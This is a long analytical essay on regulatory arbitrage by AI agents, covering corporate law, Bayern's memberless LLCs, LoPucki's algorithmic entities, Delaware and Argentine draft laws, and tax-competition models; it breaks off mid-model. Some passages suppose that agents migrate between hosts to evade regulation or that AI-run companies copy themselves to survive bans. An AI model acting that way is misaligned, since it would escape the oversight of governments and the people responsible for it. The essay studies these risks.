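# Regulatory arbitrage by AI agents and the risk of a race to the bottom

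## What regulatory arbitrage by an AI agent means

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it, without changing its economic substance. The Regulatory Review's *Tech Companies Need Their Social Licenses* gives the simplest case, in which a business incorporates in whichever of two places has lower taxes. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, without a person approving each step. Legal scholars have worried about regulatory arbitrage by AI agents since at least 2018. An agent able to run a business might register, run its software or take payments wherever the rules are weakest, and governments might loosen their rules to attract or keep that business. This loosening is usually called a race to the bottom.

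### Arbitrage and forum shopping

In 1997, the law professor Frank Partnoy defined regulatory arbitrage as financial transactions designed to cut costs or capture profits that arise from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer widened the idea to company deals and tax planning. In the abstract that TaxProf Blog (2010) printed, he describes parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment.

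One way to exploit such a gap is forum shopping, which means choosing the jurisdiction whose law, regulator or court will govern an activity. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes how Facebook did this by changing its terms and conditions so that less of its user data fell under strict European privacy law. Pollman's other example is Uber, which organised its affairs so that its workers did not count as employees, something a company can do without leaving the country.

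In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) points out that trading does not close a price gap created by regulation. Suppose capital rules add 1% to a bank's cost of holding a $100 share, but only 0.5% to the cost of a derivative with the same economic effect. The share then costs the bank $101 and the derivative $100.50, and only a change in the rule can remove the 50-cent difference. Anyone who can use the lighter rule therefore keeps the benefit for as long as the rules differ, and any pressure to close the gap falls on legislatures.

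Partnoy also objects to calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". He argues that scholars should ask, among other things, whether the people making the decision reasonably believe that their transaction deserves the lighter treatment. When an AI agent is involved, it is not always clear who those people are.

### Who does the shopping

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, uses "agents" to mean systems that can act autonomously to pursue goals. The law has difficulty with what these systems do between the instruction and the result. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions, whereas much existing regulation assumes a static product whose effects always pass through a human user. Once that assumption fails, at least three actors could be choosing the jurisdiction.

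One is the developer, the company that builds the agent or its underlying model. A developer can choose where to do its research and release its products. It has less choice about whose rules it must then follow, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that agent providers overwhelmingly serve more than one jurisdiction. It also can't count on passing responsibility to its customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a developer's warning to investors that it may face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

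The deployer is the business that uses the agent. It picks the bank, the market and the country where the company is registered. If it hands the day-to-day decisions to an agent, the result is an AI-run company that still has human owners with money to lose.

The agent itself is the most speculative of the three. An agent told to keep a business profitable might move to a cheaper host or route payments through another country as a step towards that goal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents able to migrate between hosting companies and pay over open financial networks would weaken any regulation that depends on a location or a legal entity. The argument concerns what such agents could do, and the paper also proposes ways to prevent it. The agent also remains a poor candidate for a regulated party in law. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, reports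 that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions, and asks who the "customer" is when an agent controls a wallet. On one reading of the rules for crypto-asset businesses, the platform's operator is liable for checking every agent on it.

Fines work on developers and deployers because these have assets and staff, but fines can reach an agent only through whoever hosts, pays or owns it.

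### What moves and what stays put

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), best known for its warning about companies with no human controller, distinguishes three kinds of movement that are easy to confuse.

Software is the most mobile part of an AI agent. It can cross a border as fast as someone can download it, and copies can sit in several countries at once. But the machines that run it stay in their data centres, so an agent can go only where somebody has computing power to rent out.

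Registration comes close behind. A company can change its legal home by selling its assets to a new company elsewhere, by merging into one, by converting, or in Delaware and Nevada by a procedure that lets a foreign company keep both homes. None of these requires it to move an asset or an office. LoPucki checked the law of eight jurisdictions outside the United States, among them Germany, India, Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, and found at least one route both in and out in six. Japan and China offered none. (For one of the six, a free zone in the United Arab Emirates, LoPucki inferred permission from the lack of a prohibition.)

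Assets can move too, but a government can seize them while they are in its country. It can therefore write rules that apply to companies registered abroad and enforce them against local property, or it can make compliance a condition of doing business. LoPucki reports that most governments have chosen not to use either power to override foreign company law. US states, for example, generally ask an outside company to identify itself, name someone who can receive court papers and pay a fee. Governments' weak control over foreign companies is therefore partly a choice.

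Payments are harder to assign to a jurisdiction because money on a cryptocurrency network has no obvious location. The platforms that hold agents' wallets do have one, and *SoK* predicts that the European Union's licensing rules for crypto-asset services will apply to them.

Customers mostly stay where they are, and sellers can usually tell where that is. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, all major internet firms collect location data and tailor what they show to the user's location. American courts upheld a Connecticut law on the online sale of gift cards partly because sellers could identify Connecticut buyers from their billing addresses. They upheld a California law on health claims in advertisements for water treatment on similar grounds. Neither case involved AI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the seller being human.

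A business can decline to serve customers in places with strict rules, but this limits its growth. Pollman's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) gives the example of Bird, an electric-scooter company. Operating only in cities with favourable laws would have limited Bird's ability to expand and raise funds, so it launched more widely and, after setbacks, lobbied some cities for new rules.

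### The connecting factor

A move achieves something only if it changes the fact that determines whether a rule applies. Lawyers call this fact the connecting factor because it ties an activity to a jurisdiction's rule. For example, an AI agent might run an online shop for phone chargers. Its company is registered in country A, its software runs on rented servers in country B, and all its customers live in country C. A separate firm in country D developed the underlying model.

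| Connecting factor | Whose rule applies | Matters it might cover | What escaping it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Country A | Who may direct the company; what it must disclose about its owners | Filing papers elsewhere |
| Location of the server | Country B | Data stored there; access to the machines | Renting servers elsewhere |
| Location of the customer | Country C | Safety of the chargers; advertising; refunds | Giving up sales in C |
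| Location of the developer | Country D | Testing and documentation of the model | Switching to another developer's model |

Several of these rules can apply at once, because different bodies of law use different factors. The shop may be subject to A's law on its share structure and to C's law on the fire safety of its chargers.

Legislators can also change the factor. If C's safety law covered only companies registered in C, the shop would fall outside it. C could redraft the law to cover anyone who sells to people in C, and then the shop's registration in A and servers in B would no longer matter. This is called a market-access rule, and a seller can avoid it only by giving up its revenue from C.

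Such a rule still has to be enforced. Customs officials can stop chargers at the border, but an agent that sells advice over the internet and takes payment in cryptocurrency ships nothing, so C would have to act through payment firms, app stores or the host in B. The sale of advice may also fall under many rules at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that agents which sort people's legal problems face limits on unlicensed legal practice that vary across 51 US jurisdictions.

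Registration in A does not guarantee recognition in C either. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs an identity system for agents in China, says that an identity issued there would not automatically be recognized under the European framework. Jurisdictions would need to agree to recognize each other's agent identities, and no such agreement exists.

### Why companies can choose their company law

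Under the internal affairs doctrine, governments apply the law of the place where a company is incorporated to relations among its owners, directors and officers, wherever it does business. Of the factors that could determine which law applies, the place of incorporation is the easiest to change. The practical reason for the doctrine is that a company with shareholders in thirty places could otherwise face thirty conflicting sets of rules on how to elect a board. Another argument is that people who buy shares in a company from country A have consented to A's law by doing so.

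Neither ground applies to product-safety law. The person in C who buys a charger has not agreed to A's rules, and the injury happens in C. A maker can also build different chargers for different markets, but it cannot easily have two boards.

LoPucki argues that the internal affairs doctrine is broader than its name suggests. The place of incorporation also affects creditors' claims and, more importantly for an AI-run company, how much the company must reveal about its beneficial owner (the human who ultimately owns or controls it) and whether any human must take part in running it. In the example, C's inspectors can test the charger, but A's law largely determines whether they can find out who owns or controls the shop.

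A company's freedom to choose where to incorporate depends on whether other governments recognise the choice, and some do so only in part. California applies parts of its own company law to firms that are foreign only on paper. Several European countries follow the "real seat" doctrine, which requires a company to incorporate where it is actually run. The European Court of Justice greatly limited that approach in *Centros* (1999). A company formed in the United Kingdom did no business there and wanted to carry on all its business in Denmark while avoiding Denmark's minimum-capital rule. The court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch.

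### The race to the bottom and its three tests

The classic account of what such freedom does to governments is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (1933). Thirteen companies had challenged a Florida licence fee that started at $5 for a single store and rose to as much as $50 a store for the largest chains. The majority struck down the part that charged chains more for having stores in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld it, and he used his dissent to explain how American companies had grown so large.

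States once capped a company's capital, limited its purposes and usually barred it from owning shares in other companies. *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) says the leading industrial states dropped these limits because they had come to think them futile, since companies would incorporate elsewhere. It calls the resulting competition between states a race "not of diligence but of laxity". New York lifted its cap on capital in 1890, after companies had begun leaving for New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone there. Companies kept leaving, and in the first seven months of 1899 New Jersey registered 1,336 companies with more than $2 billion of authorised capital. New York revised its law again in 1901.

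William Cary popularized the phrase "race for the bottom" in 1974 when he criticized Delaware, and Ralph Winter soon replied that competition among states for corporate charters serves shareholders. The phrase has since spread to tax, banking and now AI. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns of a "regulatory race to the bottom" if AI rules stay fragmented, because developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions. Marwala names no developer that has done so. Others doubt that the ability to move matters so much. Ilya Beylin, writing about financial institutions on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2018, called the threat "real but exaggerated".

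Part of the disagreement comes from packing three claims into one phrase. A race to the bottom, strictly speaking, is a process in which governments loosen rules to attract or keep mobile activity until all of them have weaker rules than they would have agreed on together. For that to happen, the answer to each of these questions must be yes:

1. Do the regulated move, or credibly threaten to, because of the rules?
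2. Do governments loosen their rules in response?
3. Is the result worse than what governments would have achieved by acting jointly?

The answers to these questions can differ. Companies may leave a country without its government loosening its rules, and a government may loosen a rule because it now thinks the rule was bad. Joint action also has drawbacks. A common rule can be a poor one, and *AI regulation*, an article on how governments compete through AI law, describes a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, with possible pressure towards harmonisation among clubs.

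Brandeis's history does well on the first two tests, because companies moved and New York repeatedly changed its law with New Jersey in mind. Its evidence on the third is much weaker. Brandeis blamed company law for concentrated wealth and, citing other writers, for part of the Depression, but he did not show that an agreed national standard would have prevented either. The same three tests apply to evidence about charters, tax rates, ship registers or AI laws, and a study may settle one without addressing the others.

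### Why AI might raise mobility

The case that AI makes matters worse begins with the first test. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* considers whether AI will do for mental work what the shipping container did for manufacturing. The essay argues that companies already have considerable choice about where to incorporate and pay tax. They stay where they are largely because of human ties, such as headquarters, management teams and shareholders, and because they want to list on the New York Stock Exchange and do business in major markets. As agents take over more of the work, more of a firm's labour can "hop between datacentres" instead of staying where people live. Firms would then choose locations by the supply of computing power, the price of electricity and how favourable the rules are.

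The essay's main example is scientific research. If AI systems can form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, a laboratory no longer has to be near a famous university, and a worker with little training could carry out the physical steps while an AI guides them through a headset. Existing institutions will still have the specialised equipment and practical know-how at first, and the essay describes a general trend rather than forecasting what will happen in science.

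The argument is plausible, but it applies unevenly to the connecting factors. Firms could easily move their registration long before AI, so agents add little there beyond speed and lower legal bills. Agents have a much larger effect on where work happens, and so on rules that attach to a workplace or a payroll. They have the least effect on rules that depend on where the customer is. The essay goes further and asserts that a race to the bottom exists wherever firms have a high degree of jurisdictional choice. This treats firms' movement as proof that governments respond and that harm results, the two things Brandeis's critics and successors have worked hardest to measure.

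## Companies run by AI agents in legal argument and draft law

The law treats software as property, so an AI agent cannot own a warehouse or sue a supplier as a company can. Since 2014, legal scholars have argued over whether software could gain those abilities by taking control of a company, with no human owner left to overrule it. Such a company could choose the jurisdiction with the weakest laws, and nobody in charge would fear prison. Delaware and Argentina now have draft laws for companies run by AI, which give some early evidence of how governments respond.

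### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern began the argument with the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a legal entity separate from its owners, called members, who don't normally owe its debts. American law dictates very little about how an LLC makes decisions. The members set out who decides what in an operating agreement, a private contract that courts enforce. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern argues that such an agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides. For example, it might provide that the company orders stock whenever a program calculates that it should.

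Businesses already do something like this when software works out what each owner is due. But members can amend the agreement, so the software answers to them for as long as there are any. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, removes them in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular piece of software decides.
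3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder resigns as a member.

The software is still not a legal person, but it directs a company that is one, which can sign contracts and own a house on the software's instructions.

The fourth step is the contentious one, because LLC statutes generally expect a company to have an owner. Under the uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member (an owner). New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern reads the 90 days as a default too, which an operating agreement can change or remove. The founder would therefore extend or remove the limit in the operating agreement before resigning.

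If a court rejects this, the founder has other options. One is to form two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then resign from both. Each company then has a member, but no human belongs to either. Another is to keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a nominal sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change, and then paying 20 of them to vote no on everything. No change could pass, because at most 980 members would vote yes.

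### Scherer's objection and Bayern's reply

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes that courts would let an LLC continue once its only member has gone. As Bayern recounts it, the objection starts from the wording of the statutes. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company without any persons is no longer an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers running the company, which suggests that somebody has to be there. The broader objection is that legislators who wrote a flexible form for small businesses did not mean to release software from its owners, and a court would call that result absurd.

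Bayern replies that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company exist for months with no members. Virginia allows people to form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Lawyers use such provisions to form "shelf" companies in advance for later use, though Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from a working business run by software. A company also continues to exist after dissolution while it winds up its affairs. This can take years, and the company can sue and be sued during that time.

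Bayern addresses absurdity by asking what a judge would do. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what claim the neighbours would have, or that the seller should get the house back and keep the money too.

Both sides are predicting what courts would do, and either could be wrong. Scherer's prediction seems stronger for a company that never has a member again. It would be odd to read a grace period that the parties may vary as permission to have no owners permanently, and even LoPucki, who fears these companies, calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes questionable. But LoPucki accepts that the pair of LLCs that own each other would work, and Scherer, at least as Bayern quotes him, seems to accept that determined founders could get the result they want in practice.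 Under the internal affairs doctrine, founders would need only one state to allow it.

### Whether ordinary law is enough

A company without human members is still subject to the law. Bayern stresses that a state can regulate or dissolve it, and that anyone it injures can sue it. The phone-charger shop from the previous section would have to provide safe chargers and obey consumer and criminal law regardless of its operating agreement. If the software did not hire a lawyer when a customer sued, the company would lose by default. Bayern adds that a memberless company gives software little it could not already have, because a single cooperative human can form an ordinary LLC and let an agent run everything.

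LoPucki thinks the human makes a difference because almost anyone will refuse to do some things, out of conscience or because friends object, and a government can threaten to imprison a person who doesn't. Software has no such limits unless somebody builds them in. A founder might also tell an algorithm only to maximise returns and then give up control. If the algorithm later arranged a crime, prosecutors might fail to prove that the founder intended it and have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness. Bayern acknowledges a related problem, that fraud requires human intent, but leaves it for later work.

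The objection from ordinary law is right about which rules apply, but it is less reassuring about what happens after a breach. A court can order a company with no human controller to pay damages, but the order is worth only as much as the assets the court can reach, and the court has no equivalent of prison for such a company. This is one reason the amount of money an AI-run company holds matters so much in the draft laws.

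### LoPucki's four premises

LoPucki's article turns Bayern's technique into a warning about competition between governments. The argument has four premises:

- Algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company.
- Companies can change their governing law quickly and easily by moving.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register.
- Competition to sell incorporations, known as charter competition, defeats any attempt to fix this.

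**Lawful control.** Bayern had thought the method possible for LLCs but not for corporations, because corporate statutes require a board of human directors. But Delaware's statute requires a board unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, so LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware registered the company, accepted an annual report for 2016 that named no director, and still listed the company as in good standing on its website in August 2017. This tested only whether a filing office would accept the arrangement, and a judge hearing a creditor's challenge might examine it more closely.

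The law is stricter outside the United States. All eight jurisdictions that LoPucki surveyed there require a company to have at least one owner from the start, though the owner can be another company.

| Jurisdiction and type of company | Can two companies own each other? | Humans it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | Weak prohibition | None |
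| United Kingdom company | No | One director |
| China LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor |
| Germany GmbH | Yes | One director |
| Japan LLC | Yes | One representative |
| India limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Switzerland LLC | No | One managing director |

LoPucki doesn't expect rules requiring human involvement to prevent AI agents from running companies. Supplying nominee directors, who sign what the owner tells them to sign, is a large business in corporate havens, and the busiest nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships. In most of these havens, the owner can also dismiss them at will.

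Still, the premise is weaker in Germany and India than in Delaware. It holds there only because LoPucki counts a company as algorithmic even when a human carries out the software's instructions. That human can be identified and found, and in India the designated partners are personally liable for penalties if the partnership breaks the statute.

The methods described in the previous section for changing a company's legal home also work for AI-run companies. LoPucki adds that software can move faster by copying itself. It can form a new company abroad, put an identical program in charge, and either dissolve the old company or keep both. If it keeps both, a court that revokes one company's charter or seizes its assets doesn't affect the other. Hoel and Aguirre build a scenario around AI-run companies that copy themselves in this way.

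Registering a copy of an AI-run company costs little. In 2018 LoPucki put the price of a new company at as little as $70, while Delaware charged $1,000 for incorporation within an hour. But each copy also needs computing power and something to trade with, so a company that splits into ten must divide its existing resources among them unless it can raise more capital.

LoPucki also describes copying as a hedge. Suppose ten jurisdictions are considering a ban on such companies, and each has a 90% chance of adopting it. If a company has a copy in each, one copy will survive on average. But if the jurisdictions decide independently, there is still about a 35% chance that all ten adopt the ban and no copy survives. If they decide together, that chance could rise towards 90%, so the hedge works best against governments that don't coordinate.

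LoPucki concludes that because companies can easily move between jurisdictions, rules against algorithmic control could not work until nearly every jurisdiction had them. This follows for rules that depend on where a company is registered, but not if a government requires every company doing business in its territory to disclose who controls it. Few governments have chosen to require this.

In 2018 Delaware collected the names of a company's incorporator and its registered agent, who accepts court papers for the company. The company also had to give the agent a human contact. None of the three needed to know who the beneficial owner was. If a government asked, a company run by software would have to admit that it was or invent a human owner, because the international standard defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. LoPucki thinks the lie would be risky. Corruption investigators report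 that front men usually confess when the police arrive.

The article described a bill in Congress that would have made companies name their beneficial owners, and cited an estimate that the bill's predecessor had a 1% chance of passing. Congress enacted a version, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the companies the law covered. LoPucki's description of American practice, which the Act had made partly out of date, is therefore largely accurate again.

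LoPucki argues that the problem is impossible to repair. Governments would have to regulate advanced AI directly, prohibit algorithmic control of companies, require every company to reveal its beneficial owners, and build an automated system for tracing money across borders in real time. Each change would meet resistance, most of all from governments that sell charters, since stricter rules send buyers elsewhere. LoPucki suggests that AI-run companies might also join the debate anonymously, because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that corporations may spend money to influence elections. LoPucki expects the outcome to be more extreme than the usual race to the bottom, leaving company law with "no meaningful regulation at all".

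This is the least secure of the four premises. The disclosure law passed despite long odds, which shows that competition for charters doesn't always block such rules, although the law's later retreat shows that they may not last. LoPucki's own evidence also suggests that some buyers want rules. A company without a board would struggle to sell shares to the public, and a firm buying another's assets usually asks for a lawyer's opinion that the seller had authority to act. A charter that reassures banks and customers is worth something to an honest business. Charter competition could therefore produce some restrictions. The studies of company value and registration in later sections address whether it does.

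### Delaware's draft

Delaware is the most successful seller of charters in the United States and earns a substantial part of its budget from them, so its plan for AI-run companies is a good place to look for the loosening that LoPucki predicted. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft dated 2 June 2026, with no bill number or named sponsor. Supporters argue that without such a law the activity would go offshore.

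The draft combines a new type of company with a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme in which officials suspend some rules for selected firms. An AI agent manages the company "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company must have exactly one member and dissolves if it has none. The member can be a human or a Delaware entity, but not another company of the new type. Only entities can apply to the sandbox, however. These provisions prevent both memberless companies and pairs of companies that own each other, at least for companies formed under the new law.

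The draft doesn't guarantee a human owner, because an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member and nothing expressly requires a human to own that LLC. The draft does require a human contact, called the member representative, much like the contact in existing law that LoPucki found uninformative. However, a committee has to approve every applicant and can ask for more information, so an ownerless LLC would have to get past reviewers who are looking for problems.

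#### Capital and the liability shield

The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. The company must hold at least that much in cash or near-cash, and its assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum. If the minimum were $100,000, a company with $400,000 of liabilities would need more than $500,000 in assets. The company must also be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. It can't pay money out to the member if that would take it below this standard.

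In return, the member gets a broader liability shield than usual. A person who sends an agent to do business can ordinarily be liable for what the agent does, but under the draft the member isn't liable on that ground if the company was adequately capitalised at the time. The member loses this protection if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include anyone who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind.

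The capital rules may also weaken limited liability. A member of an artificial intelligence company (AIC) must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce that duty. Suppose the agent causes an accident and a company with $500,000 of assets faces a $5 million claim. The capital test counts contingent liabilities, so the claim would leave the company short of capital, and a creditor could argue that the member must make up the difference. Under another clause, however, a member does not owe the company's debts merely by being a member. The draft doesn't explain how the two clauses fit together. Limited liability would give the member little protection here if courts sided with creditors, but otherwise an injured person could collect only what the company had.

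#### Records and intent

The agent must make a signed record of every action it takes. The sandbox participant, the business that owns the company, must keep all trial records for at least two years after the trial ends and give them to the administrator on request.

The draft also addresses the problem of intent, which Bayern set aside. It presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. A customer suing for fraud would not first have to show that a human knew of the fraud or intended it. The company would have to rebut the presumption, which may be hard given how much a modern AI model can derive from its training.

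#### What counterparties learn

Before dealing with anyone, the company must identify the business behind it and give that business's contact details. It must also state that the trial is temporary, that a liability shield applies, and that Delaware does not endorse the product, and it must provide an address for complaints. Its name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. Concealment was central to LoPucki's fears, and a company that obeyed these rules could not hide that software runs it.

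Trials are open only to counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would allow an AI-run company in the sandbox to sell to a business such as a restaurant, but not to individual consumers.

Anyone who deals with the company after receiving the disclosures would also accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes. Delaware law would govern the company's contracts unless they provide otherwise, and its liability for injuries unless the usual conflict-of-laws rules require another choice. Contracts and injury claims fall outside the internal affairs doctrine, so factors other than the place of registration normally determine which law applies to them. The draft would give the place of registration more weight in some of these matters, so the choice of Delaware would matter more.

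#### Exemptions and the agency veto

Applicants list the Delaware rules they want waived. The administrator must ask each agency that enforces one of those rules whether it agrees, and a refusal binds the committee. An agency that licenses insurers could therefore keep its rules in force for an AI-run insurer even if everyone else wanted to waive them. Criminal and consumer protection laws still apply in every case, as does liability for damages. The exemptions cover only Delaware's rules, so a company that sold to businesses in California would still have to follow California's.

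The committee has ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, and normally decides within 30 days. It can also make agreements with regulators elsewhere, including abroad, to let Delaware's participants operate there and to recognise companies those regulators have authorised.

#### Time limits and shutdown

The sandbox would last 30 months from its start date, and each participant must finish its trial within 24 months of receiving a registration number. A company that receives its number after the first six months would therefore have less than 24 months before the sandbox ends. The act itself would lapse 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

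The administrator can suspend a participant at once and order its company to dissolve. Grounds include breaking the law, operating outside the approved business, or doing anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The administrator can also act on a reasonable belief that such conduct is about to happen. Applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent, and describe the emergency measures they would use.

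A participant can appeal only to the committee. The draft makes the committee's decisions on admission and expulsion final and removes judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law. This lets officials expel a company quickly, but a competitor or a worried resident could not challenge a company's admission in court under that law.

Outsiders would have trouble learning enough to complain, because the papers that participants submit are not public records. Officials may, however, share them with other agencies and with foreign regulators that supervise the participant. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the end of the last trial. By then the act may have expired or be close to expiring, so legislators might have to vote on extending it before they had the full results.

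### Argentina and the blockchain laws

Argentina's bill for non-human corporations also gives people roles in the company, but it puts more of their money at risk. It provides for a human representative and for a promoter, the person behind the company's creation, who has unlimited liability. An injured customer could therefore pursue the promoter for everything the company failed to pay. Delaware's draft, by contrast, requires the owner to contribute capital but, subject to exceptions, protects the rest of the owner's wealth.

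The difference matters for forum shopping. A promoter who expects an agent to cause large losses would prefer Delaware's liability shield, provided the capital requirement was low. A promoter with little personal wealth might not mind Argentina's unlimited liability, because victims can recover only what the promoter is able to pay. A capital requirement addresses that problem, but officials may set the minimum too low, which unlimited liability guards against.

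Several jurisdictions had already adapted company law to software before either text appeared. Vermont created a type of LLC that, in words Bayern quotes, may arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Wyoming passed a law for decentralised autonomous organisations in 2021, and the Marshall Islands followed in 2022. These organisations are groups that pool money and make decisions through code on a blockchain. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several American states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code, and describes civil society groups drafting a model law for other countries to adopt.

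These laws fit LoPucki's story better than Delaware's draft does. Small jurisdictions offered a new product to a mobile industry, and others soon followed with similar offers. But imitation alone doesn't show a race, because legislators may copy a law either to avoid losing business or because they think it is a good one, and the statutes look the same either way. The code also usually carries out rules that people have voted for, unlike an AI agent that decides for itself what to buy.

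### States that refuse AI personhood

Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. These laws are evidence that competition for AI-run businesses does not force every government to welcome them.

The three states may give up very little by denying personhood to AI, however. Bayern's method doesn't require a state to treat software as a person. The LLC is the legal person, and the software only determines what it does. A law that denies personhood to AI doesn't by itself prevent a company from following an algorithm's decisions, and under the internal affairs doctrine, Idaho would normally respect the governance of a company formed in a more permissive state. To stop such companies, a state would have to regulate who may control a company and apply that rule to companies registered elsewhere.

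### Do the drafts show governments loosening their rules?

The argument that AI-run companies would otherwise go offshore is the motive described in the second test of a race to the bottom. Whether Delaware's draft counts as loosening depends on the baseline.

The draft is looser than a rule that humans must manage every company, and its exemptions and shield are real concessions. But it is stricter in most respects than Delaware's existing law. BA 230 Corporation, for example, needed neither a committee's approval nor an activity log. The draft also leaves the ordinary LLC statute unchanged, so a founder who wanted the fewest rules could set up an ordinary LLC and quietly let an agent run it.

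The new form mainly offers that founder legal certainty, above all about who pays when the agent does harm. This looks more like competing on respectability than on lax rules. It also counts against LoPucki's forecast of no meaningful regulation, as does Argentina's decision to leave a promoter fully liable. Under both texts, a court can still pursue someone, though in Delaware that may be another company.

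Two drafts cannot show whether there is a race to the bottom, partly because a race would show up in later revisions. Legislators who feared losing business to a rival could drop the activity log or widen the liability shield, and a third country could copy the form without the safeguards. The Delaware draft sets no figure for minimum capital, and the Secretary of State might be able to lower the amount without a vote if companies began to register elsewhere.

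## Economic models of competition between jurisdictions

Economists have modelled competition between governments, mostly over taxes, since the 1950s and have reached opposite conclusions. In some models, governments have to serve people well because people can move elsewhere. In others, mobility leaves every government with less revenue than its residents want. The models differ in only a few assumptions, so one can check which of those assumptions fit a company run by an AI agent.

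A rule that costs a business a certain amount each year affects its choice of location much as a tax of the same amount would, so models of taxation carry over to regulation fairly well. One difference is that a tax raises money, while a rule leads to benefits such as safer products or less fraud, which may go to people in another country.

### When mobility disciplines governments

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argues that people reveal how much they value public goods when they choose which town to live in. If a government instead asks people how much they would pay for a park, they have a reason to understate the amount, because they hope to enjoy the park while others pay. Each town offers a set of services at a certain tax, and a family that moves to a town with good schools and high taxes shows that it values the schools. With enough towns to choose from,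 the result comes close to that of a private market.

One of Tiebout's examples is a town with a 500-yard beach and an ideal population of 13,000. If lifeguards across the country win a pay rise, taxes go up in every beach town, and residents who rarely swim compare the extra tax with the cost of moving inland. If enough of them leave, the country ends up with fewer lifeguards. This is not a race to the bottom, because the people who now have fewer lifeguards are the ones who preferred lower taxes.

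Tiebout's argument needs strong assumptions. People must be free to move, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and not be tied down by a job. One town's services must also not affect people in another. This last assumption fails for much of what an AI-run company does. A family that leaves a beach town gives up the beach, but when a company registers abroad to avoid a safety rule, its customers stay where they are and bear the risk. Ralph Winter's defence of charter competition is closer to Tiebout's case, because shareholders who dislike a state's company law can refuse to buy the shares.

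### When mobility starves them

*Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) models a country of many identical jurisdictions. Land can't move but capital can, and the country has a fixed amount of capital. Each local government wants the best for its residents and assumes that the others won't react to what it does. It pays for services with a tax on capital and a limited head tax, which takes the same sum from everyone.

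Suppose that a government raises its tax rate T on a stock of capital K by a small amount ΔT. It gains K × ΔT if no capital leaves. Let e be the percentage fall in the tax base for each 1% rise in the rate. Once the government subtracts the tax it loses on departing capital, its extra revenue is only K × ΔT × (1 − e). Its residents still lose the full K × ΔT. Capital can earn the going return elsewhere, so it won't accept less here, and local landowners bear the tax. Each unit of revenue therefore costs residents

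K × ΔT ÷ [K × ΔT × (1 − e)] = 1/(1 − e).

For example, a 10% tax on a base of 1,000 raises 100. Raising the rate by a hundredth, to 10.1%, costs residents about 1. If e is 0.2, the base falls to 998 and revenue rises by about 0.8, so each extra unit of revenue costs residents 1.25. If e is 0.5, the base falls to 995 and revenue rises by about 0.5, so each extra unit costs them 2. If e is 1, the increase raises no extra revenue.

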